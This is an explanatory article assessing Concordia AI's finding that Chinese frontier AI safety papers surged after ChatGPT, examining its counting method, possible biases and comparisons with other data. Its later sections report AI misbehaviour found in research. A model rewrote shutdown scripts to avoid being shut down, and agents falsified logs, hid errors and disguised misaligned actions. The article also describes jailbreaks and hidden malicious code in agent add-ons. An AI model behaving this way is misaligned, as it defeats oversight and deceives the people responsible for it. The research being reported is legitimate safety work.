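# Concordia AI's finding that Chinese frontier AI safety research surged after ChatGPT

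## Concordia AI's claim and the assertion it answers

Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance. Since October 2023 it has published surveys of what Chinese researchers, companies and officials do about the risks of advanced AI. In them it reports that Chinese researchers now publish far more technical papers on the subject than they did in the months after ChatGPT's release. In the second survey, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI reported an average of six such papers a month over seven months, roughly April to October 2023. For April 2026 it counted 57, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

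Commentators cite the finding to dispute a common assertion in American debates about AI policy that China ignores AI safety and that any restraint by the United States would therefore only give China the lead.

"After ChatGPT" means after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot, and does not specify what caused the growth. The dataset behind the 2024 survey starts in April 2023, more than four months after the release, so its monthly averages show growth within the ChatGPT period but do not compare it with the years before.

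### Concordia AI and its reports

Concordia AI (安远AI) introduced itself as a social enterprise in the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*. It advises on AI safety and governance, supports people working on AI safety in China, and promotes international cooperation. It describes itself as independent and says it is neither affiliated with nor funded by any government or political group, but this description does not cover its commercial ties.

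Brian Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI. Tse worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI safety, and is also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a short biography on a Singapore government website. Kwan Yee Ng is the other person who speaks publicly about the reports. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast interview with Tse and Ng, introduced Ng as senior programme manager. Ng was then also on the writing team of the international scientific report on advanced AI that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

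Concordia AI takes part in the debate that its figures inform. Tse has written in the American press that the United States should take AI safety as seriously as China does. But the organisation also publishes results that reflect poorly on Chinese developers. It runs a website that scores frontier models on capability and safety. The podcast host Nathan Labenz pointed out in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that the models on the site that anyone can download, most of them Chinese, tend to score worse on safety than the mostly American models that companies keep on their own servers.

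The series of reports began on October 23, 2023, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. The first edition was about 160 pages long and came out shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, where Tse shared it with other attendees. The second edition, a deck of 107 slides, followed on May 14, 2024. The most recent edition appeared with an interactive website on July 14, 2026, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced. It covers July 2025 to June 2026, and its authors are Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Ng and Tse.

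Technical research is only one part of these reports. The 2024 edition also has sections on China's part in international governance, its domestic rules, the practices of its AI companies, and the views of its experts and public. In *AI Policy in China*, an October 2024 talk presenting that edition, Ng (2024) kept to the policy material and left out the papers for lack of time. Concordia AI briefed the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute, among others, on the first edition, so the reports reach policy advisers as well as researchers.

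### Frontier AI, safety and security

Concordia AI limits its reports to what it calls frontier AI. The 2024 edition sorts AI systems by how general they are and how much harm they could do. It includes highly capable general-purpose models, with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples at the lower end, and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. It excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because Concordia AI rates them as narrow and low in risk. It also excludes GPT-3, the general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2020, as "sub-frontier". The first version of ChatGPT ran on a GPT-3.5 model, so by this definition general-purpose frontier models hardly existed before ChatGPT, and few earlier papers could have studied one.

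Concordia AI uses "safety" to mean protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, whether from accidents or misuse, and "security" to mean protection of the AI systems themselves from attack and compromise. Preventing a chatbot from helping someone make a chemical weapon is a safety problem, while preventing a thief from copying the chatbot's model file is a security problem. Concordia AI excludes security work of this kind, along with data security, the physical protection of computing sites, and lethal autonomous weapons. It includes topics that belong to both fields, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks and a model's ability to withstand inputs that an attacker has designed to mislead it.

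The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety and AI security, because the word 安全 means either. Huey-Meei Chang made the same point in a written statement for a United States Senate forum on AI. When a Chinese text doesn't make clear which is meant, Concordia AI translates the term as "AI safety/security". A reader who always translates it as "AI security" will miss work on frontier risks, and one who always translates it as "AI safety" will see concern about frontier risks in documents about censorship or data leaks. In 2024 Concordia AI noted that several influential Chinese industry associations had set up projects or committees on 人工智能安全, and that these dealt mainly with content and data security.

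Three more terms recur in the papers and the arguments about them. Alignment is work on making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Interpretability is work on explaining what happens inside a model, for example by finding which internal signals go with which beliefs or decisions. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. Chinese leaders also use this phrase, and some foreign listeners suspect they mean control over society. Labenz thinks that reading is incomplete rather than wrong.

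### What the first edition reported about research

The claim of a surge goes back to the October 2023 edition. In its summary, Concordia AI wrote that Chinese technical research on AI safety had become more advanced "in just the last year". It cited a surge of preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from at least thirteen notable Chinese laboratories, and took this as a sign of growing interest among Chinese scientists.

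According to the summary, Chinese laboratories trying to get models to pursue the right goals mostly used variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. This was already the industry's standard method, and companies use it as much to make chatbots helpful as to make them safe. Concordia AI rated Chinese work on robustness, the ability of a system to keep working properly under unusual or hostile inputs, as internationally notable. Several groups had studied interpretability extensively, though more in computer vision, where systems classify images, than in language models. Some researchers had built safety tests for Chinese language models, but those tests did not cover dangerous capabilities.

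Part of this research, most clearly the work on image classifiers, would not count as frontier work under the definition that Concordia AI adopted for its later counts. The 2024 edition supports this, since Concordia AI raised the bar for its list of key research groups and dropped five of the original thirteen because they had published too little relevant work since 2023. One merger and four additions brought the list to eleven. The observation of a surge in 2023 was therefore less precise than the monthly averages published with the second edition, and it covered a somewhat different body of research.

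According to the first edition, a few leading Chinese experts had voiced worries about the risks as early as 2016. The release of GPT-3 in 2020 drew in more academics, but not enough for either of the country's two main AI conferences to give the subject its own session. In 2023 one of the two, the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, held in-depth discussions of frontier risks, and several Chinese experts signed international open letters about them. On this account, the interest began before ChatGPT and became more common in 2023.

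Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, gave a similar description. He told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that work on the risks of more powerful systems had progressed substantially in the past few years. He attributed this partly to policy and partly to laboratories and researchers, especially at Peking University and Tsinghua University.

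In the same summary, however, Concordia AI called Chinese laboratories' approach to governing their own frontier risks largely passive. It also wrote that the government had strong regulatory tools but did not yet use them against frontier risks.

### The assertion that China ignores AI safety

Labenz calls the assertion the "but China" endpoint of American policy arguments. Someone proposes a duty, a standard or a pause for AI companies, and someone else replies that China does not care about AI safety and will never slow down. Labenz made the episode to refute this reply, after spending two weeks in China in July 2026, and he thinks people use it less than they once did. Ng told the Carnegie Council in May 2024 that, after ChatGPT, some influential voices had presented AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. Tse wrote in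 *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an op-ed for Time, that the logic of "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" pervades American policy and technology circles.

All three reject the assertion, and none names anyone who holds it. Politicians and witnesses who speak on the record tend to make narrower statements. In September 2026, President Donald Trump was asked about slowing AI development over safety and cybersecurity fears. He gave China as the reason not to, adding "Whoever wins AI wins", as The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) reported. In the same week, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, argued that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its competitive edge over China. Qi (2026) relayed the remark from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is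 not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was calling for a slower pace at the time, but held that the United States can slow down only as far as it can without China catching up.

These remarks depend only on the claim that China would keep going if the United States stopped, which a government might do even while worrying a good deal about the risks.

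Another objection is that the Chinese government can't be trusted. In June 2023 the journalist Geoffrey Cain (2023) told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was wrong to invite China to help shape global safety guardrails, because China is a one-party state that has used AI to carry out genocide against an ethnic minority. Chang similarly wrote that liberal democracies, not the Chinese Communist Party, should determine how AI "aligns". People who hold this view could accept all of Concordia AI's figures and still oppose cooperation.

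What remains under the heading "China ignores AI safety" is three claims about three groups of people:

- **Researchers:** Chinese scientists do not work on the safety of advanced AI.
- **Companies:** Chinese developers do not practise it, and release their models without proper testing or safeguards.
- **The state:** the Chinese government does not care about it and would never slow AI development for its sake.

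Named sources seldom make the claim about researchers in such stark terms. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) cites a related but much milder claim by Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He said that people in China expressed concerns about advanced AI less commonly than people in the West did. This comparison allows for some Chinese concern.

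Critics of the companies can cite a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm found published safety results for 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests without publishing the results.

A state can care about a risk without slowing down for it, so the claim about the state has two separate parts. Trump and Johnson address the second. China's foreign ministry also addressed it in September 2026, when it dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", as Lee (2026) reported in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Before meeting President Xi Jinping that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same.

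People who reply to the assertion do not always distinguish the three groups. In an August 2025 op-ed in Time, Tse mainly cites Chinese government actions, then adds that the number of papers on frontier AI safety in China had more than doubled over the past year. The actions bear on the claim about the government, while the papers bear mainly on the claim about researchers. Thorbecke (2026) separates the groups more carefully in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, a Bloomberg column. The column cites Concordia AI's findings that monthly papers rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, and that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release in the past year.

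## How a paper comes to be counted

The monthly figures come from a list of papers that Concordia AI compiles. It explained its method in the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* and put the list in an online database, with the full rules under its "Guide" tab. The list published with that edition covers April 2023 to May 2024.

### The rules for inclusion

Concordia AI first collected papers and preprints on frontier AI safety to which Chinese authors had made a "substantial contribution". In the slides of the 2024 edition, it does not define this phrase or specify whether an author counts as Chinese by nationality, employer or place of work.

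Next, Concordia AI kept only the papers that study frontier models. Most of these papers are about large models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and some are about AI models for scientific research. It wanted a clearly defined list that it could be confident in, and accepted that this would exclude many safety-relevant papers on smaller models.

Concordia AI then sorted the papers by research direction, using categories inspired by the work of the American AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and several co-authors. The examples below come from the same slides.

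| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions benefit society | A Fudan University method for aligning AI agents with social norms |
| Robustness | Resilience to disturbance from outside | A study by Tsinghua University and the company RealAI of image attacks on Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V |
| Systemic safety | Broader risks that involve AI, including cyberattacks, misuse of science and deepfakes | A test by Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China for misuse in chemistry |
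| Monitoring (evaluations) | Detecting hazardous capabilities as they emerge | Tianjin University's OpenEval, which tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" |
| Monitoring (interpretability) | Explaining a model's internal behaviour | A Peking University study that read a language model's beliefs from its neural activations |
| Monitoring (other) | Remaining work on monitoring | Research on trojans (hidden triggers in a model) or on calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) |

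### A paper that counts and one that does not

SALAD-Bench is a set of more than 200 test questions from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, in categories such as biological and chemical harms, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and psychological manipulation. It easily qualifies because a Chinese laboratory produced it, so Chinese authors clearly made a substantial contribution, and because it tests large language models with questions about misuse that could do serious harm. Concordia AI classifies it under monitoring (evaluations) and adds one paper to the total for its month. When looking for the leading research groups, Concordia AI also credits each of the paper's last two or three authors with one paper.

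The choice of category is the least certain step. Evaluations are supposed to detect hazardous capabilities, but a harmful question can also test whether a model refuses to answer, which is closer to alignment. Robustness and monitoring also overlap. Concordia AI puts a Peking University and WeChat AI study of backdoor attacks under robustness, although trojans, another name for backdoors, belong under monitoring. These choices change each research direction's share of the papers but not the total.

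Suppose a team at Peking University trains a small language model, weaker than GPT-3, in a game that rewards lying. The team finds an internal signal that appears just before the model lies, and shows that suppressing it makes the model honest. The authors are Chinese, and the subject is close to loss of control, since a system that lies to its overseers is harder to correct. But the model is below the frontier, so Concordia AI would leave the paper out. If the team repeated the experiment on Llama 2, which Concordia AI classes as a frontier model, the paper would count.

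This affects some subjects more than others. A lot of interpretability research uses small models because they are cheaper to train and easier to analyze. Concordia AI says this is partly why interpretability makes up such a small share of its list.

### Key research groups and the quality of their work

Concordia AI also uses the list to find the groups behind the papers. In machine learning, the senior researcher who supervised a project is usually listed last, so Concordia AI recorded the last two or three names on each paper as "anchor authors". A group counts as a key research group if at least one member was an anchor author of at least three papers on the list. Eleven groups qualified in May 2024.

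The threshold favours groups with one prolific leader. A laboratory where a single professor supervised three papers qualifies, but one where five professors supervised two each does not, even though it produced ten papers.

In its review of 2024, Concordia AI counted 24 groups that met the three-paper threshold, using a list that had grown to cover April 2023 to mid-December 2024. It mentioned no time limit for the three papers. If any three since April 2023 were enough, a group could qualify by continuing at its old pace for another seven months, and some of the increase in groups would come from the longer period covered.

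To judge the quality of the groups, Concordia AI looked at the anchor authors' earlier records. It checked whether they reported a best-paper award or nomination from any of nine leading machine learning conferences, and whether they appeared on a list of the top 2% of scientists in their field, which Stanford University researchers compile from citation data. Eight of the 11 groups had an anchor author with at least one of these honours. Six groups had someone with an award or nomination, seven had someone on the Stanford list, and five had both.

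Concordia AI called these measures incomplete and lagging, though standard in the field. The lag is serious here because the Stanford list used citations up to the end of 2022, and Concordia AI's list of papers starts in April 2023. None of the safety papers could have helped anyone onto the Stanford list, and an anchor author may have earned a place on it with work on image recognition. Concordia AI also gave no figure for Chinese AI groups in other fields to compare with the eight out of 11. The result shows that established scientists were supervising safety research in most of these groups. Concordia AI went further and inferred that their future safety research was likely to be of high quality.

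A paper adds one to the total whether it comes from a prize-winning group or an unknown one.

### Which way the errors run

If Concordia AI missed a third of the relevant papers every month, its totals would be too low but its growth rate would be right. Counting errors could make the claim of a surge wrong only if the error rate changed over time.

Deciding whether a paper is relevant to safety takes judgment, and a stricter reader would count fewer papers. Concordia AI's affiliates and collaborators helped curate the database, and outside experts suggested improvements to the method. The slides include no figure for how often two people reached the same decision about a paper. The compilers may have come to know more laboratories and searched more thoroughly each year, which would exaggerate the growth. Or the field may have outgrown their network, in which case they missed more papers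 and the true growth was faster than reported.

Better searching is unlikely to explain most of the rise. The count for April 2026 was more than nine times the 2023 average, so for better searching to explain all of the rise, Concordia AI would have had to miss about nine in ten relevant papers in 2023.

Counting only papers on frontier models is a bigger problem. It makes the count too low as a measure of all Chinese safety research, and it could also make the growth look too fast. A researcher who studied the safety of small models in early 2023 and switched to Llama 2 a year later would enter the list as a new contributor, even though their interests hadn't changed. If Concordia AI has kept the threshold at the level of GPT-3.5, more papers qualify every year because more models meet it as they improve, including small and cheap ones. If it has raised the threshold, some papers that would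 have counted in 2024 no longer do. Counting the papers that Concordia AI excluded each year would show how much of the rise comes from researchers changing models.

Whether two of the 11 key groups from 2024 count as Chinese depends on the definition. Microsoft Research Asia is in Beijing but belongs to an American company. ByteDance is a Chinese company, but its safety researchers were in the United States, and Concordia AI left them off its chart of the groups' locations. Concordia AI still listed both as key groups, which raises the total. The Microsoft papers are better evidence against the claim that scientists in China ignore AI safety, because scientists working in China wrote them.

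Counting papers by international teams also requires a judgement about how much of the work must come from Chinese authors, and a lenient standard raises the count. For example, one paper that Concordia AI highlighted, on the risks of AI agents in science, came from an international team that included a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

Including preprints also raises the count, because some of them would fail peer review. But conferences take months to accept a paper, so a count without preprints would always be out of date. Including them would exaggerate the growth only if the share that would fail peer review had risen.

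Concordia AI gives every paper equal weight, whatever its subject. Its rules count research on watermarking, which helps people recognise machine-written text, and on jailbreaks, which bypass a chatbot's safeguards. Neither need have anything to do with a system that resists correction. Readers who take "frontier AI safety" to mean work on loss of control will overestimate how much of that work there is, and the total could rise even while that work declined.

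### Concordia AI's ties to the people it reports on

Concordia AI has reasons to want the count to rise, because it supports the field whose papers it counts, and more papers are partly a sign of its own success. By 2024 it had organised what it described as China's first fellowship in AI safety and alignment, and had co-hosted a full-day forum on the subject at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's 2023 conference.

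Concordia AI also has an interest in how people abroad see Chinese AI safety work. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a Concordia AI delegation briefed OpenAI staff in October 2026 on China's approach to AI safety. Tse and Ng said the discussions covered Chinese research and a possible international effort to slow the development of more powerful systems. American researchers asked them how seriously Chinese companies and scientists took the risks. It is easier to win support for a joint slowdown if the delegation can answer that they take them very seriously.

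Some of Concordia AI's ties are with organisations it assesses. In the summer of 2025, it and Shanghai AI Lab published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). They also published an analysis, based on that framework, of the risks of Chinese and foreign models. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers counted in the 2026 edition, EconoTimes reported, so Concordia AI decides which of its partner's papers qualify. The possible effect on the total is small, however, because excluding all of the laboratory's papers would lower the count by about a tenth.

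In the 2024 edition, Concordia AI disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It didn't name the companies, but wrote that none of its financial dealings with them were related to the report. It also held the post of deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee.

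In November 2026 Concordia AI published a safety evaluation commissioned by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. Some of the findings are unflattering. In tests without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being shut down, though Concordia AI cautioned that models often recognised such tests as tests. Jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

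The DeepSeek contract has little effect on the paper count, but it matters more for Concordia AI's assessments of companies. In the 2024 edition, Concordia AI wrote that DeepSeek's V2 model lacked concrete safety measures. In the next edition, it will be judging a client. Tse is an author of both the surveys and the DeepSeek evaluation.

### Whether outsiders can check the list

The best reply to these doubts is that people outside Concordia AI can inspect the list. A sceptic can remove the watermarking papers, or those from ByteDance's American staff, and count again. Inspecting the list is a good way to find papers that don't belong, but finding papers that Concordia AI missed takes a new search.

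The reply is strongest for 2023 and 2024. Concordia AI's review of 2024 describes the latest confirmed update of the database, which runs to mid-December 2024. Checking the figure for April 2026 requires a later list. It is unclear whether the website Concordia AI released with the 2026 edition lists the individual papers, and whether the older database is still public.

Concordia AI may also have changed its rules for the 2025 and 2026 editions. Its review of 2024 already described the list as papers "by Chinese institutions", where the May 2024 edition had referred to a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. The new wording may be shorthand for the same rule, or a narrower rule that leaves out some international teams. EconoTimes reported the results of the 2026 edition but not the rules.

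Comparisons within one edition are therefore more reliable than comparisons between editions. The rise between June 2025 and April 2026 comes from a single report, presumably with one set of counting rules. The much larger rise since 2023 is reliable only if those rules stayed roughly the same across editions.

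## The counts from 2023 to 2026 and how they compare with others

Concordia AI's count rose from about six frontier AI safety papers a month in mid-2023 to 57 in April 2026.

| Period | Papers a month | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | Average over seven months |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | Average over six months |
| January to mid-December 2024 | 18 | Average for the year |
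| June 2025 | Around 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

The averages up to April 2024 come from *The State of AI Safety in China*, and the average for 2024 comes from Concordia AI's review of that year. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the July 2026 edition, as EconoTimes reported them.

June 2025 looks like an ordinary month when checked against a total from Concordia AI's newsletter. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the database held over 700 papers from April 2023 through November 2025. At Concordia AI's averages of about seven papers a month for 2023 and 18 for 2024, about 63 of them date from 2023 and 216 from 2024. That leaves about 420 for the first eleven months of 2025, or 38 a month, provided that Concordia AI did not later add many papers to the earlier years. The estimate also fits Tse's statement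 in August 2025 that the number of papers had more than doubled in a year.

### How fast the count grew

The count grew by a factor of 2.5 from 6 to 15, and by a factor of 9.5 from 6 to 57. The increase to 57 is about three and a quarter doublings in the 33 months from July 2023, the middle of the first period, to April 2026, so the count doubled about every ten months.

This calculation compares a single month with an average, and single months vary by chance. If papers appeared independently, a month with an expected count of 57 could easily have anywhere from 42 to 72. Allowing for chance in both figures, the true growth factor is between 6 and 14, and the doubling time is between nine and twelve months. The real uncertainty is larger, because researchers tend to post preprints around conference deadlines. But comparing yearly averages gives much the same result. They rose from 7 papers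 a month in 2023 to about 38 in 2025, a factor of 5.4 in 22 months, or a doubling every nine months. The growth is therefore not due to picking a good month, though the comparison still assumes that Concordia AI's rules stayed the same.

Chance matters more for the rise from 36 to 57, or 58% in ten months, because both figures are for single months. Under the same assumption about chance, the underlying growth could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 100%.

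The rise was also uneven. If Concordia AI's averages are roughly right, it counted about ten papers a month in November and December 2023 and about 17 a month from January to April 2024. The count then stayed near 18 for the rest of the year. Early in 2025 Concordia AI wrote that this steady rate "might indicate that interest has leveled off" after the rise that followed ChatGPT. The monthly average then doubled in 2025. Percentage growth appears to have slowed to a doubling every 15 months between June 2025 and April 2026, although the monthly count rose by more papers in those ten months than in the whole first surge.

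### Who writes the papers

The number of key research groups has grown much less than the number of papers. Concordia AI listed 13 groups in October 2023, 11 in May 2024 under the stricter rule, and 24 that December. The July 2026 edition lists 28, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes.

Between December 2024 and April 2026 the monthly count of papers tripled, but the number of groups on the list rose only from 24 to 28. A fixed threshold of three papers would probably have let many more groups qualify as papers accumulated. Concordia AI may have tightened the rule again, for instance by counting only recent papers, or it may have merged some laboratories. Established groups may also have written most of the additional papers, or many may have come from supervisors with only one or two each. Unless the 2026 rule is known, the increase is weak evidence in either direction about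 how many groups have taken up the subject.

The lists are more useful as a guide to where the work happens. Universities have dominated them since 2024. Concordia AI found two private company laboratories among the key groups in May 2024 and five at the end of that year. In 2026, eight of the 28 groups were outside universities, including companies and state-backed laboratories.

If Shanghai AI Lab still accounted for roughly one paper in ten in April 2026, it contributed to about six papers that month, as many as Concordia AI found in all of China in an average month of mid-2023.

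### From alignment to agents

In May 2024 alignment was the most common subject, and work on interpreting frontier models was scarce. Several groups were studying unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, listed a ByteDance paper on unlearning among the best machine learning safety papers of 2023. Yang Yaodong of Peking University had written on "weak-to-strong correction", which *The State of AI Safety in China* treats as an early attempt at supervising models too capable for people to check unaided.

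Alignment and robustness remained the main subjects through 2024, but interpretability papers grew in both number and share. Researchers looked for the neurons, layers and attention heads (components that pass information between words) on which a model's safe behaviour depends. Concordia AI also found 17 papers that year with "agent" in the title, about 8% of the total, and expected work on agents to grow. AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

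By spring 2026 Concordia AI was describing a "flood" of papers on the safety of agents. All five papers it summarised in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* were on this topic. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the company China Mobile gave ten frontier models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Some agents falsified logs and hid errors when they detected signs that they might be shut down. A Fudan University team built software that generates test environments, and observed that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence while stronger ones disguised their misaligned actions as legitimate. Another team hid malicious code in the add-on packages that coding agents use. Its attack succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 11% for a cruder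 version.

The first two of these studies are more closely related to loss of control than most of the work on watermarking or jailbreaks that the count also includes. It is unclear what share of the total such studies make up, because Concordia AI chose these papers as highlights. The same issue lists seven more papers without summaries. None has "agent" in its title, and they cover topics such as fine-tuning, jailbreaks, interpretability and the use of models in science. The 2024 database also has no "agents" category. A paper on agents can belong to alignment, robustness or monitoring, so alignment may still have been the largest category in 2026.

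### Growth in the field as a whole

Safety research also surged outside China. The table gives the number of AI safety papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, which receive submissions from all over the world. A language model identified the safety papers from their titles and abstracts. The last column gives Concordia AI's monthly averages, including the estimate for 2025 derived above.

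| Year | Safety papers at the three conferences | Share of all accepted papers | Concordia AI's monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | No count |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | No count |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 18 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | About 38 |

From 2023 to 2025, the number of safety papers at the conferences grew 7.4-fold, and Concordia AI's count grew about 5.4-fold. In 2026, ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers, 8.3% of their total, before NeurIPS had taken place.

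The two series measure different things. The conference figures leave out preprints that never reach a conference, and they include interpretability work on small models, which Concordia AI excludes. They also include an unspecified number of Chinese papers, and conferences accept papers months after they are finished. Still, the two series grew at similar enough rates to rule out reading Concordia AI's finding as growth in China alone. If anything, the worldwide conference count grew a little faster.

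### What "after ChatGPT" can mean

Concordia AI's dataset starts in April 2023, so it can't show whether Chinese interest in safety was already rising quickly before ChatGPT. Extending it back to 2021 or 2022 would not help much, because a near-zero count for those years would partly reflect a lack of frontier models to study.

The conference figures go back further, but only for the field as a whole. The number of safety papers grew by about 75% a year from 2019 to 2022, from a very small base, and by about 150% a year from 2022 to 2025. Growth sped up after ChatGPT, but it had started earlier. According to Concordia AI's first edition, Chinese experts had also voiced concern before ChatGPT, in 2016 and 2020.

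Whether ChatGPT caused the acceleration is harder to establish. The case for it is that the chatbot made the abilities and failures of language models obvious to everyone, which gave researchers a reason to study them and companies a reason to build their own. Chinese work on the safety of large models did become common in the following year and a half. But several other things happened in the same period, and each could have raised Concordia AI's count:

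- **Open models.** Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, so university groups could study the inside of a model that met Concordia AI's definition of frontier. The first sharp rise in the count came a few months later, around the turn of 2024, and a year after ChatGPT.
- **Regulation.** Rules that China issued in July 2023 require developers of public chatbots to register them and to test them for safety and security. By the end of 2024 developers had registered 302 systems, as Concordia AI reported. The tests deal mainly with political content, discrimination and similar domestic concerns, but companies that must pass them have a use for research on how to make models refuse requests.
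- **More research on language models of every kind.** English-language articles on large language models grew by 886% worldwide between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, an update from a research-tracking project at Georgetown University. Even if researchers had devoted a constant share of that work to safety, the number of safety papers would have soared.

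ChatGPT helped bring about some of these developments. China probably would not have written rules for chatbots in 2023 without it. It is plausible that the arrival of capable chatbots led to more safety research, but the data do not show that ChatGPT's release alone caused the ninefold rise.

ChatGPT's release explains the growth since 2025 even less well. By then the count had been level for most of a year, and much of the new interest was in agents. In the spring of 2026, Concordia AI said that a surge of attention to agent safety was due to OpenClaw, an autonomous agent about which Chinese cybersecurity authorities had issued several warnings.

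### Whether China's share rose

Concordia AI counts only Chinese papers, so its counts can't show whether China gained on other countries. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown project, counts research by country. It trained a machine learning model to find AI safety articles in a large collection of academic literature, and it counts an article for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there.

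ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles worldwide from 2018 to 2023. Research grew 312% over that period, with an especially big jump in 2023. American organisations had authors on 30% of the articles and Chinese ones on 12%, which put China second. Safety made up only about 2% of all AI research. ETO defines safety very broadly, including security and related concerns, and calls its figures estimates because its model sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

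The newest ETO data cover 2019 to 2024. Comparing ETO's figures for safety research with its figures for all AI research can show whether Chinese safety research grew faster than Chinese AI research in general.

| 2019 to 2024 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles | 6,772 | 11,829 |
| Share of the world's AI safety articles | 12% | 21% |
| Growth in AI safety articles | 365% | 66% |
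| All AI articles | 459,932 | 261,681 |
| Share of the world's AI articles | 25% | 14% |
| Growth in all AI articles | 119% | 35% |

Some increase in Chinese safety articles was to be expected, because Chinese AI research as a whole grew to 2.19 times its earlier level. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) also reports Carnegie China's finding that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. But Chinese safety output grew faster than Chinese AI research overall, to 4.65 times its earlier level, so safety's share of that research roughly doubled. In the United States, safety's share rose by about a quarter.

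China's safety output also grew faster than that of any other country in the top ten except India, and the ratio of Chinese to American output almost tripled. These figures are better evidence that China rose relative to other countries than anything in Concordia AI's series, but they cover a much wider field and end in 2024. ETO's Chinese total averages more than 90 articles a month over the six years, while Concordia AI counted 18 a month in 2024.

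Even after this growth, only about 1.5% of China's AI articles concern safety, compared with about 4.5% of America's. China produces a quarter of the world's AI articles but an eighth of those on safety. The share varies by institution. At Tsinghua University it is about 4%, close to the American average, and Tsinghua has more articles among the most cited 10% in safety than any other institution in the world. At the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest producer of AI research, it is about 2%.

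ETO's three editions can't be used to track changes in China's share, because ETO changed its data on authors' employers before the newest one. In the earliest, *The state of global AI safety research*, 58% of the most cited safety articles had American authors and 20% had Chinese authors. The shares were 44% and 18% in the next edition and 30% and 16% in the newest data. The American share appears to fall steeply and the Chinese share mildly, but the change in data also affected the totals. An earlier count of 30% of 45,000 articles comes to about 13,500 American articles, while the newest edition lists only 11,829 for a later period, when American output was growing. The growth rates within the newest edition avoid this problem.

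### Articles in Chinese

ETO's Almanac covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, so it leaves out work published solely in Chinese. CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, has compared publication trends for AI research in general with and without the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a major Chinese-language database. CSET's own collection of literature includes CNKI alongside mostly English-language sources, and CSET cautions that its counts may differ from those of analysts who leave the database out.

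Adding a source of Chinese-language articles would raise China's total for safety research and hardly affect America's. China would need about 5,100 more articles to match the American total in ETO's newest data, or three in Chinese for every four it already has in English. The count would need a careful definition of safety research, since a search for 人工智能安全, which can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security", would also return articles on data security and content control.

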